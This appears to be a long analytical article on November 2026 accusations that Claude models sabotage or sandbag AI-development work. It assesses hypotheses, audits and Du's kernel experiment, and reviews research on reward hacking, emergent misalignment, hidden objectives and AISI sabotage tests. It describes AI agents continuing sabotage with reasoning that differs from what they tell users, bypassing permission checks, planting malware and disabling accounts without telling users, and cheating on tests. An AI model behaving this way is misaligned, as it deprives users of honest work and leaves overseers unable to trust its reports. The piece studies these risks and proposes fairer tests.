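The heads of two companies whose models compete with Claude joined the discussion. Elon Musk joked about a "KarenBench", a benchmark to test whether agents secretly misbehave. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested that every cluster of AI agents may in future need a supervising AI, like a school hall monitor, to watch for sabotage. His company makes the model that Astropulse and Kozloski used for their audits, but a monitor would be just as useful for checking the company's own Gemini models.

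## Whether Claude could undermine work without being trained to

Claude may be undermining some of its users' work even if Anthropic is telling the truth about its intentions. Engineers shape a language model's behaviour indirectly, by choosing the texts it learns from and rewarding some of its answers over others. The model picks up habits from both, including some that nobody wanted.

A company can give an honest but wrong account of what it taught a model, and Anthropic has been mistaken about its own training before. In 2025, METR asked how much pressure training had put on the reasoning that Claude Opus 4 writes out before it answers. Such pressure can teach a model to write reasoning that looks acceptable instead of reasoning that reveals what it is thinking. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says that Anthropic first called the pressure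 negligible, then looked again when METR asked for details and found evidence that it might not have been. METR did not accuse anybody of lying.

In November 2026, Elon Musk and John Schulman each suggested how Claude might have accidentally learned to undermine AI research. Musk blamed the text Claude was trained on, while Schulman asked whether the way Anthropic had limited Fable 5.2 could be the cause.

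### Musk's hypothesis

Musk was replying to a screenshot of the passage in the June system card where Anthropic cites its ban on using Claude to develop competing models. According to 新智元, he reasoned that this passage and the terms containing the ban end up in Opus's training data, so Opus may have concluded that it should covertly sabotage anything connected with AI development, however loosely. Musk offered no tests, but the idea can still be examined. For it to be true, the text has to be in the training data, and Claude has to draw a lesson from it about its own conduct, follow that lesson over the user's instructions, and hide what it is doing.

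Claude's training data very likely included the terms. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports training the models partly on public web pages, with a knowledge cutoff of June 2026. The card in Musk's screenshot came out on 9 June, so the training data could have included it too, although Anthropic filters its data and may have removed it.

However, OpenAI's terms contain a similar ban, and models from every company learn from much the same internet text. If reading a ban were enough, GPT and Gemini would also obstruct AI research, and Claude would have as much reason to protect OpenAI as Anthropic. Musk's hypothesis therefore requires the further assumption that Claude treats a rule for Anthropic's customers as its own duty. This isn't absurd, since Claude has learned that Anthropic is its developer.

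Experimental evidence suggests that models can pick up behaviour from descriptions of it. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright, Denison and colleagues (2025) had a language model write two sets of invented documents, one in which Claude often cheats on its tasks to get a better score and one in which it never does. Neither set contained worked examples of cheating. A model they trained on the first set flattered users more, reasoned more deceptively and occasionally overwrote the tests meant to check its code. The worst of this behaviour disappeared after the researchers added the kind of training companies use to finish a product.

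That experiment supports Musk's general mechanism better than his specific claim. The researchers wrote many documents about how Claude behaves, whereas Anthropic's terms are a few pages about what customers may not do, among trillions of words of training data. Released Claude models have also been through the finishing stage of training, which removed the worst effects in the experiment.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025) invented 52 quirks of the automatic systems that score a model's answers during training, such as giving recipes higher scores if they include chocolate. They trained a model on documents describing all 52, then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, which it had encountered only in the documents. The researchers also trained it not to reveal what it was doing. Three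 of the four teams that tried to find the hidden objective succeeded.

A model can act on something it has only read about. But the model in this experiment had already been rewarded for 47 similar behaviours, and there is no sign that Anthropic rewarded Claude for obstructing anyone. METR found the auditors' success only mildly reassuring, because the planted behaviour was broad, common and easy to trigger. A habit of writing slightly worse code for AI researchers would be much harder to catch.

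Musk's argument gets weaker when the lesson has to override the user's instructions. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a constitution, a long document describing the values and conduct the company wants from it. The constitution allows Claude to decline a task openly, but not to hand over watered-down work while pretending otherwise. For Musk to be right, a legal page that Claude encountered in passing would have to influence Claude more than a document Anthropic deliberately trains it on. Training sometimes fails, and Keeper's logs show a sub-agent putting its own rule above an instruction, but that rule came from ideas about discrimination, not competition.

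It is also unclear why Claude would hide its resistance. A model that acted as if it were enforcing Anthropic's terms could simply refuse, as the company's filters do. The best explanation is that a model might learn the secrecy together with the restriction from its training data. The June card described limits that would be invisible to the user, and the press called them "secret sabotage". The same worry applies to the November posts, which contain many descriptions of Claude as a saboteur and may end up in the training data of future models.

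Anthropic could filter such texts out of the training data. In 2025, METR suggested removing discussions of scheming, mainly so that a model would have to work out its own strategies. The same filtering could naturally extend to stories about Claude sabotaging competitors.

### Schulman's question

Schulman is an expert on training models through rewards. 新智元 reports that he wanted to know whether Anthropic had used less training data on the restricted subjects or had added a step near the end of training to damage the model's skills in them. He worried that such a step could cause sandbagging on long tasks even if nobody intended it.

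The two methods can produce equally slow kernels, but only the second leaves the model with skill that it could hide. A late training step might reward mediocre kernels or train the model on examples of them, and the model might then keep most of its skill but learn not to use it. It could learn just to write kernels in that style, which is harmless. It could also learn to do less than it can when the work might speed up AI, and that behavior could spread to an image model's training code.

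Training a model to do one harmful thing can sometimes make it behave badly in unrelated situations. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gives a user code with security holes and doesn't mention them. On a selection of unrelated questions, the new model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, these answers disappeared, even though the code was the same.

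The second result matters for Schulman's question because it suggests that the apparent reason for bad work affects what a model learns from it. Training Claude to give poor kernels to people who had asked for fast ones would resemble the first set of examples, though it would be milder, since a slow kernel is not a security hole. Sandbagging that spread only to similar kinds of code would also be harder to notice than the obviously hostile answers in the experiment.

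MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues (2025) found behavior closer to the November complaints in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. The researchers, mostly at Anthropic, taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on real tasks from the company's own training where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to do things that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting such cheating, it sabotaged the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

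In that experiment, a coding agent damaged research without being trained to. But the researchers had chosen tasks that were open to cheating and made sure the model knew how to cheat. Unlike a pixel-art generator, the research it damaged would have helped to detect cheating models like itself. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable on those tasks, the misbehaviour mostly did not spread.

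Anthropic takes this kind of spread seriously. In an early draft of its sabotage report on Opus 4.6, it described cheating in training as the main way it could foresee a model acquiring dangerous goals. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* says METR objected that such goals might also come from the text a model is first trained on or from later training on examples. Musk and Schulman suggested roughly these routes months later. METR dropped the objection after Anthropic revised the report.

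Press accounts of the dispute include no answer to Schulman. Arbus's phrase "in training", which Pearl quotes, does not settle the question, because both of Schulman's methods happen in training. The launch announcement that Breunig quotes mentions only "steps to limit advances", which fits leaving something out slightly better than damaging something. But a model that improves in general usually gets better at kernels too, even without special practice, so keeping Fable 5.2 level with Opus 5.5 may have taken more than leaving out some data.

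In its checklist for the 2025 review, METR had privately asked Anthropic a similar question, whether Opus 4 had undergone any training that would "silently" reduce skills relevant to AI research. Anthropic responded to the checklist, but METR was not free to publish the responses. The responses would not settle the matter for Fable 5.2, a much later model, but they show that Anthropic can discuss the subject with outsiders. If Anthropic told the public which of Schulman's two methods it used, that would reveal little about how to train a model.

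### What tests of Claude have found

Before the dispute, Anthropic had spent more than a year assessing whether its models might commit sabotage. In its reports, it defines sabotage risk as the risk of "autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". It judged the risk very low but not negligible for Opus 4 and 4.1 in 2025, and again for Opus 4.6 in March 2026. METR agreed with the conclusion both times but criticised parts of the reasoning.

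One danger Anthropic considered for Opus 4.6 was sabotage of research at other large AI developers. METR thought Anthropic should state openly that its reassurance depended on no other major developer using Claude on a large scale, possibly with weaker safeguards. So both organisations had considered a catastrophic version of what Schirano later complained about.

By September, Anthropic had raised its rating from "very low" to "low". In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic attributes the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, which had made the company less certain. Anthropic kept the "low" rating for Opus 5.5, and Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with that rating for Mythos 5.2.

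None of these ratings can clear Claude of the November accusations, because an agent could spoil a hundred small projects without making a catastrophe more likely. Less dramatic findings in the same documents are more relevant. METR found that Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs on one set of long software tasks, probably over twice as often as Opus 4.5. In its reasoning, it also often excused an incomplete solution as "directionally correct" or unlikely to matter. An agent with that habit could easily tell Keeper's leadership that every preference was working, without planning to deceive them.

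Anthropic also monitors how its staff use Claude. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked, Mythos 5.1 had bypassed a safeguard or permission check, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic reports that the model did this to finish the user's task and that monitoring found no sandbagging. Anthropic also found Mythos 5.1 less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints. These results are reassuring, but sandbagging is hard to monitor for, because a weak answer looks much the same whether or not the model could have done better.

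If Musk is right, Claude behaves well until a job involves AI development. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) calls misbehaviour that appears only in particular circumstances "context-dependent misalignment". It rates the expected harm from severe, undiscovered forms as low, but lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

The most relevant outside tests come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body. Its paper *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* covers four Claude models from before the summer: Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The testers gave each model the role of a research agent inside an AI company and asked it to carry out whole tasks unaided, in 297 scenarios. Some of the research would have threatened the model's own continued operation. AI graders and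 human reviewers read the records and found no case of a model starting to sabotage the work on its own.

That counts against Claude having a general tendency to sabotage AI research, but it doesn't rule out rare sabotage. If each scenario ran once per model, a true rate of about 1% could still produce no cases in 297 attempts. All the tasks were safety research, so a model that would sabotage only work that makes AI more powerful might have passed. UK AISI also found that all four models could reliably distinguish its scenarios from real use when asked to, so they may have behaved better than they would for a customer.

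In a further test, the institute gave each model a job in which an earlier agent had started to sabotage the research. The model could correct the damage or continue the sabotage.

| Model | Actively continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| Opus 4.6 | 3% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0% |

When the earlier record contained reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning didn't match what it told the user in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI doesn't know what causes the difference. The result shows that a Claude model can conceal sabotage, as Musk's hypothesis requires, but only in cases where the testers had supplied the start of the sabotage.

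The test also resembles the way a coding agent hands work to sub-agents. At Keeper, one sub-agent extended another's restriction instead of questioning it. No sub-agent there is known to have reasoned about sabotage, but in both cases a model accepted what an earlier one had begun.

Later models may be more likely to undermine work. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, reports that the British institute found Mythos 5 about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research. How serious that is depends on the underlying rate, since seven times one in a million would still be very rare. Even so, results from older Claude models are a poor guide to newer ones.

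The models at the centre of the dispute have had less outside scrutiny of this kind. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5, probably the model Keeper used, on five tasks over ten business days before its release. METR wanted to find out how much the model could speed up AI research, and stated that it had not tried to assess the model's alignment, meaning whether its behaviour fits what its makers and users want.

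Claude agents can do damage with little provocation, as an August 2026 experiment showed. According to VentureBeat's *Three Claude agents given conflicting orders sabotaged each other*, three copies of the same model were given conflicting orders for migrating the same backend code on a shared server, and none knew about the others. Each took the others' changes for hostile interference. The agents disabled accounts and planted malware, and they didn't tell their users. One reasoned that sabotage was necessary to prevent a larger outage. In similar tests, newer models negotiated better, though they sometimes used deception.

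Nobody had trained these agents to attack each other. The conflict came from their orders, and each could regard the damage as part of its job. Keeper's agents also had conflicting aims over skin tone, but they worked for the same company and did not attack each other. The experiment is better evidence that an agent can do harm and not report it than that Claude opposes AI research.

### Why Opus 5.5 is a problem for Schulman's explanation

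新智元 asks why Opus 5.5 would hinder AI researchers if Anthropic had not limited its research skills. Arbus says the overcaution also occurs in Opus 5.5. A late training step applied only to Fable 5.2 can't have caused it there, and can't have caused Keeper's trouble in October either.

Schulman's explanation could still hold if Anthropic had secretly damaged Opus 5.5's skills as well, but there is no evidence of that. Anthropic rated Opus 5.5's AI research skills at or slightly above those of Mythos 5.1, which had come out three weeks earlier. Schulman's question is still a good one about Fable 5.2, and it may matter for some complaints about that model. 新智元 connects it with the timeouts in Xinya Du's kernel test. But his explanation does not account for the wider pattern that the accusers describe.

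Musk's hypothesis avoids this problem, because the training data of every recent Claude model probably included Anthropic's terms. But it fits the individual cases badly. Even with the loose connections Musk allowed for, the game studio's advertising code and Keeper's skin-tone preferences would be unlikely targets. Of the detailed cases, only Astropulse's image generator is the sort of work Claude would sabotage if Musk were right, and some of the generator's faults look like simple programming errors.

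A broader version of Musk's idea explains the cases better. Claude may absorb many kinds of norms from its reading and apply them where the user doesn't want them. Ideas from discrimination law could have produced Keeper's rule, and a general respect for regulation could explain why an agent obeyed a draft at the game studio. This version is compatible with Arbus's account of overcaution, which describes how a rule takes hold during a long job but not where it came from. It also drops the most damaging part of Musk's accusation, that Claude is defending Anthropic's business.

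## What the evidence shows when it is tested

Any of these explanations could be right for a given project, and a developer's quickest way to choose between them is to ask Claude. 虎嗅网 reports that many people treated Claude's admissions as firm proof of sabotage.

### Confessions

Breunig thinks such questioning proves nothing. After a long and disappointing session, he writes, a model "will almost always apologize", even for a good choice. He suggests testing this by waiting until a model has done excellent work, then pretending to be angry about it and watching it give in.

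Breunig blames the training that makes models good at following instructions. A user who asks "why did you sabotage this?" assumes that the model did, and a model that tries to please will build on that assumption. He cites a Google DeepMind study, *XYEval* (2026), which tested agents on tasks where the user gave misleading advice. The agents often adopted the advice as their own idea, and their use of phrases such as "I think" more than doubled. *XYEval* did not test accusations, but the same habit would lead a model accused of freezing a layer on purpose to say that it had.

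*Did you lie?* (2026) measured false confessions by asking three models about traits that nobody had trained into them, such as making up citations. Llama-3.3-70B, an older model from Meta, wrongly admitted to four such traits on 17.5 to 20% of the questions. Two newer Qwen models, from Alibaba, did so on 2.5% or fewer.

"Almost always" may be too strong for recent Claude models. In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) tested 60 models in scenes where a user repeats a demand over four turns, for example by insisting ever more angrily that 5 × 9 is 54. Newer models gave way less often. On the second set of scenes, Anthropic's models gave way 7% of the time, compared with 38% for OpenAI's and 44% for Google's. Parikh also mentions research by Alnasser and colleagues, who found that models usually maintain their claim when they apologize. A model can say "I'm sorry this run disappointed you"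 without confessing to anything.

A model can work out 5 × 9, but it may have no way of finding out why it froze a layer six hours earlier. Claude is also firmer in some situations than in others. In *SayDo* (2026), researchers had models control a robot one action at a time and asked them to do something hazardous. Claude Fable 5.2 nearly always declined at first, but it went ahead in 54 of 220 episodes after the user pushed back. The GPT models never gave in.

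A firm denial or confession from Claude would not settle much anyway. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that language models lack access to the internal processes that produce their outputs, so a model explaining its own decision is probably composing a plausible reason rather than remembering the real one.

How much a confession should count depends on how often an innocent model would make the same one. In an invented example, a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that Claude sabotaged her project, and a guilty model would confess 95% of the time. If an innocent model would confess 80% of the time, a confession raises the chance of sabotage only to about 1.2%. If an innocent model would confess 5% of the time, the same confession raises it to 16%. Before using a confession as evidence, she would need to know roughly how often the Claude model she accused would confess when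 innocent.

Asking Claude why it did something can still help a developer find the cause. Breunig mentions a programmer, Jesse Vincent, who always asks models why they did something odd, because the answer often brings up a stray bit of text from hundreds of lines earlier. If Claude answers that it was following a note in the settings file, the developer can open the file to check. She can also read the code to check an admission that it does something different from its documentation, but she has no similar way to check an admission that Claude meant to deceive her.

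Kozloski's logs are better evidence than any of this, because Claude wrote them while it was working and before anyone accused it.

### Audits by a rival model

An audit at least produces something other people can examine. But what the auditor reports depends partly on what the user asks for.

In a small experiment published with the code-review tool *cross-agent-review*, Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex reviewed six changes, five with a planted bug and one that was correct. Claude reported an average of 12.5 findings on the correct change when the instructions were adversarial and left out the programmer's opinion of the work, compared with 6 when the programmer sounded very confident. These averages are rough because each comes from two runs, but they suggest that a reviewer given adversarial instructions can report a long list of problems in correct code.

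Astropulse reported that Claude had "spiked every codebase it touched". A reviewer that nearly always finds something wrong would be expected to find problems in every project. To learn more from the audit, he would have needed to know what the same audit finds in projects that Claude never touched.

A model can also act on a suggestion that it would recognise as wrong if asked. In *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026), researchers gave five coding models an incorrect diagnosis of a bug and told them to repair the code. The models followed the diagnosis and made more errors than when they worked out the problem alone. When asked whether the diagnosis was right, the same models overwhelmingly recognised that it was wrong. A model acting as an auditor might accept a user's suggestion that sabotage occurred in the same way.

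Gemini Neon may also have favoured its own style. Astropulse had Neon judge Claude's code after Neon had built the competing version. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the models it tested preferred their own output to better human work.

The missing control is a blind audit, in which the auditor compares several authors' versions of the same program without knowing who wrote them. *Trying to Trick Claude About Urgency* describes a blind audit that tested whether talk of deadlines made Claude write worse code. The experimenter copied six versions of each program into folders labelled A to F in random order. A fresh copy of the model scored them side by side from 1 to 10 without knowing which condition had produced each one, and the experimenter matched the letters to the conditions only afterwards.

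A test of the November accusations should use an auditor model that wrote none of the versions. Whoever runs the test should ask that model what faults each version has and how serious each one is, without mentioning sabotage. If Claude's versions had about as many serious faults as the others, Astropulse's audit would be weak evidence about Claude in particular. If they had many more, and mostly in AI projects, his suspicion would become much more plausible.

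Even a badly designed audit can find real faults, though it can't establish the motive behind them. In *cross-agent-review*, Claude caught the planted bug in every run. Keeper's unit test gives the same result whatever Kozloski told Gemini to look for. Anyone with Astropulse's code could check whether the text conditioning was frozen.

The 1.6-fold speed-up that Astropulse reported needs a control too. Programmers can usually make working code faster on a second pass, because they write the first version mainly to get it working. If Neon could also make its own first drafts 1.6 times faster, a speed-up of that size would be normal for a second pass.

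### Astropulse's two image models

The comparison of 24,000 steps with 4,000 looks more like an experiment than the audit does, but the two runs differed in much more than the coding model.

Astropulse seems to have built the Claude version first. If so, by the time he finished the Neon version he had seen the bad pictures and probably knew better which instructions mattered. He may also have fixed problems with his captions or settings. If Neon could read the earlier code, it could also avoid Claude's mistakes. A second attempt often goes better even when the same person makes both. He could have checked for this by having Claude start again from an empty folder, with the instructions he eventually gave Neon.

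The step counts are also hard to compare, because a program can show the model any number of pictures in one step. If the Claude version used eight pictures a step and the Neon version used 64, Claude's 24,000 steps would amount to 192,000 pictures and Neon's 4,000 steps to 256,000. The run with one-sixth as many steps would then have been the longer one. These batch sizes are invented, but Claude's code repeated its gradient accumulation several times in each step, so a step clearly did not mean the same thing in every program.

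More training isn't always better, either. A model that trains for too long on a small collection can start to memorise the pictures and then do badly on requests that differ from them. One artist's work is a small collection for an image model. Somebody could test this by comparing the Claude version's pictures at 4,000 steps with those at 24,000.

*Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* (2026), the report of Xinya Du's experiment, describes Astropulse's post as a comparison of training curves, which show a model's error as training goes on. Two programs that calculate the error differently can produce curves at different heights for equally good models, so such curves are less objective than they look. The pictures avoid that problem, but Astropulse judged them himself and knew where each had come from. He could have shuffled them and asked a few other pixel artists to choose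 the better ones.

None of this explains the frozen text conditioning, since Claude had an explicit instruction about it. But Breunig had a similar experience and didn't conclude that it was sabotage. When he was running experiments on decision models, an offhand remark or a question he wanted to save for later would lead Claude to change many variables in the next run without telling him. He then had to find the changes and repeat the run.

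Breunig had similar trouble with OpenAI's GPT and with GLM, a Chinese model. He says it happens even with models whose safety guardrails have been removed. He wrote a skill that tells the agent to change one thing at a time and keep everything else fixed, and it largely solved the problem. This is only one person's experience, but it is evidence against sabotage, because a model that was deliberately sabotaging his experiments would be unlikely to stop when given instructions for running them properly.

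### Xinya Du's experiment

Du, the University of Texas researcher whose results Arbus cited, kept the model and the task the same and changed only the information Claude Code had about the purpose of its work. The experiment ran 295 sessions with Opus 5.5, according to Cornelißen's article *Claude-Sabotage* (2026), published on his site KIberblick.

Each task came in three versions. The first contained only the task. The second added that the code would become training data for a new language model. The third included that statement and added that no human would review the output.

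The added statement does not quite match the accusers' situation. Astropulse wanted code that would train a model, whereas Claude learned in this experiment that a model would train on the code itself. A Claude that wanted to hinder AI development might object to both, but it could waste computing time with a slow kernel in the first case and teach the new model bad habits with bad code in the second. The statement also did not mention a competitor of Anthropic.

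The main task came from KernelBench, a collection of problems in which a model must speed up parts of neural networks by writing its own kernels. Each problem starts with code in PyTorch, the standard toolkit for such work. A kernel counted as a success only if it compiled, gave correct answers on fresh inputs and ran faster than PyTorch.

Du's first run covered eight network designs. Claude's success rate was 0.92 on the plain task and 0.69 when it received both statements, a fall of 25%. Sessions also took 42% longer. These results looked like strong support for the accusers and spread quickly.

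Another researcher then pointed out that Du had overlooked the effect of the time limit, which stopped every session after 20 minutes. In the first run, 5% of the plain sessions hit the limit, compared with 39% of those with both statements. A session cut off by the limit may have no finished kernel, even if five more minutes would have produced an excellent one. The longer sessions could therefore have caused the lower success rate, so the two were not independent signs of trouble.

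Du repeated the experiment on 36 network designs that the first run had not used, and the gap in success shrank to 7%. The 95% confidence interval ran from 25% worse to 11% better, which includes no effect and, at its edge, the original 25% gap. The larger run therefore made a large effect much less likely but did not refute the first run.

The first result was fragile because it depended on so few designs. If Claude happens to struggle with one design out of eight, that design accounts for an eighth of the result, however many times the experimenter repeats it. Cornelißen adds that Du had chosen designs on which the success rate could still rise or fall. He also notes that comments in the first run's checking script revealed the purpose of the study. Every version used the same script, but if Claude read the comments, it might have reacted differently to the added statements.

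According to 虎嗅网, Claude wrote about a quarter more code and executed more commands in the larger run when it received the statements. Du considered this evidence against sandbagging. らぼまる's *Claude Code、タスク指示文の影響を予備検証* (2026), a Japanese summary, quotes the reason that "the sessions do more work, not less". This is a good argument against a model that reduces its effort, but a weaker one against a model that deliberately wastes the user's time and money, since extra work can waste both.

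### The sessions that ran out of time

Arbus used the larger run to defend Claude. According to 新智元, he wrote that Claude performed the same with and without the statement about training, excluding sessions that timed out. 新智元 replied that the statement had raised the share of timeouts from 21% to 36%, and took this as a sign that Claude was dawdling.

Dropping those sessions could hide the effect Du was looking for. The table below applies the reported timeout rates to 100 sessions of each kind. The numbers of sessions and of fast kernels are invented.

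| | Plain task | Told about training |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions started | 100 | 100 |
| Timed out | 21 | 36 |
| Finished | 79 | 64 |
| Finished with a fast, correct kernel | 71 | 58 |
| Success rate among finished sessions | 90% | 91% |
| Success rate among all sessions, if every timeout fails | 71% | 58% |

Among the finished sessions, Claude appears to do equally well whether or not the user mentioned training. But a user who started 100 jobs about training would have received 58 fast kernels by the deadline, compared with 71 for a user who never mentioned it. The entire difference comes from the sessions Arbus dropped.

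Counting every timeout as a failure can mislead in the other direction. In Du's first run, seven of the sessions that timed out had already saved a kernel, and five of those kernels passed the test. If every timed-out session in the table had saved a kernel and 70% of those kernels passed, the totals would rise to about 86 and 83, and the gap would almost disappear with every session still counted.

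Timeouts can also hide a drop in performance. Hard kernels are more likely to run out of time, so the sessions that finish tend to be the easy ones, especially in the column with more timeouts. Suppose 50 of 100 jobs are easy and all of those finish. With the plain task, Claude succeeds on all 50 easy jobs and on 21 of the 29 hard ones that finish. When it knows about the training, it succeeds on 48 of the 50 easy jobs and 9 of the 14 hard ones that finish. It does worse on both kinds of job, yet its success rate among finished sessions only falls from 90% to 89%, because a smaller share of those sessions are hard jobs.

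新智元's conclusion also goes too far. A rise from 21% to 36% could easily be chance if each condition had only 36 sessions, one for each design, but would be fairly unlikely to be chance if each had 100. The difference had also shrunk considerably since the first run, mainly because far more of the plain sessions now timed out. A slower session doesn't necessarily mean Claude was wasting time. Du suggests that Claude may spend the extra time checking its work, but the cause is still unknown.

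A longer time limit would help separate these possibilities. After 40 minutes or an hour, most of the late sessions should finish with good kernels if Claude is being thorough, but many should still have none if it is wasting time. The experimenter could also save the best kernel at every minute, so that readers could compare the two conditions at any deadline.

### The bug in the training program

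In Du's second task, Claude had to find and fix a bug that the experimenter had planted in nanoGPT, a small public program for training language models. In some sessions, Claude also knew that no human would check the result. The task gave a model inclined to hinder AI development a good opportunity, since it only had to leave the bug in place.

Claude found the correct fix in all 81 sessions. It took an average of 5.7 turns with both statements instead of 4.8, but the median time hardly changed, at 91 to 92 seconds. The repaired program trained equally well each time.

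If Du divided the sessions evenly, 54 of them included at least one of the statements. Even with no failures in those 54 sessions, the true failure rate could be as high as about 5%, so the result can't exclude occasional sabotage. Claude also found the bug every time, so the task was too easy to reveal small differences in quality. An agent trying to avoid detection might do subtler damage than leaving an obvious bug in place. But the result counts against the claim that Claude sabotages machine learning "at every stage".

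Neither task shows why Claude took more turns. A Hacker News commenter asked whether the same thing would happen in work unrelated to AI if Claude were told only that nobody would review it. A careful programmer who learns that no colleague will check her code might check it more thoroughly herself. Du's experiment had no version that mentioned only the missing reviewer, so it can't separate that effect from the effect of the training statement. In the larger kernel run, Claude did worse with the training statement alone than with both statements, which is the opposite of what one would expect if it were looking for a chance to cheat unseen.

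The experiment also left out Fable 5.2, the model whose research skills Anthropic had limited. It didn't test other companies' models either, and GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, might take extra turns after the same statements.

### What the broader benchmarks add

Larger studies have found that recent Claude models are very good at research and other professional work. These results make it harder to believe that the models sabotage research in general, but are weaker evidence on whether they sabotage particular projects.

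*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments in eight open-ended AI research tasks. Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts. If Claude sabotaged AI research at every stage, it should have done badly at this. However, because the coding agent was fixed, the study did not measure how faithfully Claude writes and edits the code for a training run, which was the subject of most of Astropulse's complaints.

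Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six fully met the standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings.

These weaknesses help explain the complaints. A researcher who lets an agent run overnight and finds that it settled for its first idea has good reason to be disappointed, though she would often have been disappointed with another company's model too.

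Breunig notes in his post that Fable 5.2 scores below GLM-5.3 on a test of AI development skills. Either Anthropic's announced limit or sandbagging should produce a low score on such a test, so the result doesn't help distinguish between them.

An average can hide selective sabotage because a rare fault barely changes it. If Claude secretly halved the quality of its work on one job in a hundred, its average would fall by half a percent, too little for a benchmark of a few dozen tasks to detect, even though the affected customers would lose half the value of their work. If the sabotage targeted Anthropic's competitors, the tests might never trigger it, because a study by an independent research group does not look much like a start-up building a rival coding agent.

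### A fair test

A better experiment would give Claude the same job for a rival's language model, for a weather model, and with no stated purpose. In half the sessions of each kind, it would also tell Claude that nobody will review the code. This would separate the effect of the purpose from the effect of having no reviewer, and show whether Claude reacts only to the combination.

The experiment should give the same jobs to other companies' models. If Claude's success rate fell by ten points when the code was for a rival, and GPT's and Gemini's fell by as much, the wording probably affects all the models. A fall in Claude's rate alone would be much more suspicious. The experiment should include both Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, since only Fable 5.2 has the announced limit.

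A test needs about 200 sessions in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 90% to 80%. Detecting a fall from 85% to 79%, about the size of the gap in Du's larger run, takes about 640 per condition. Du had 295 sessions in total. Comparing Claude's fall with another model's roughly doubles the number needed per condition. Using many different jobs is also better than repeating a few, for the same reason that Du's first result was invalidated.

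Cornelißen advises developers who want to try a smaller version themselves to start every run in a fresh session, with the same model, project files, tools and time limit. They should record the quality of the result separately from the steps, time and cost, so that a timeout is not mistaken for bad work. File names and comments in the checking code should not reveal what the test is for.

Kernels are easy to test because a computer can time them, but slow code was only part of the complaint. The experimenter could also include a few explicit orders in each job, like Astropulse's instruction not to freeze the text conditioning, and have a program count how often the agent disobeys. If the agent disobeyed simple orders more often when the code was for a rival, a limit on ability would not explain it. After each session, a reviewer who doesn't know the stated purpose could compare the agent's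 summary with the code to see whether the agent reported its changes. That would test the most serious accusation, that Claude hides what it does.

The jobs should also resemble real work and last for hours, because a short test gives an agent no time to build up rules of its own. Du's nanoGPT sessions took about a minute and a half, whereas Keeper's trouble developed over weeks of notes and sub-agents. A company could make two copies of a real project that differ only in a page describing the product's purpose, and give Claude both with the same list of tasks. The company would need many such pairs, which is expensive, but each pair would also produce code it could use.
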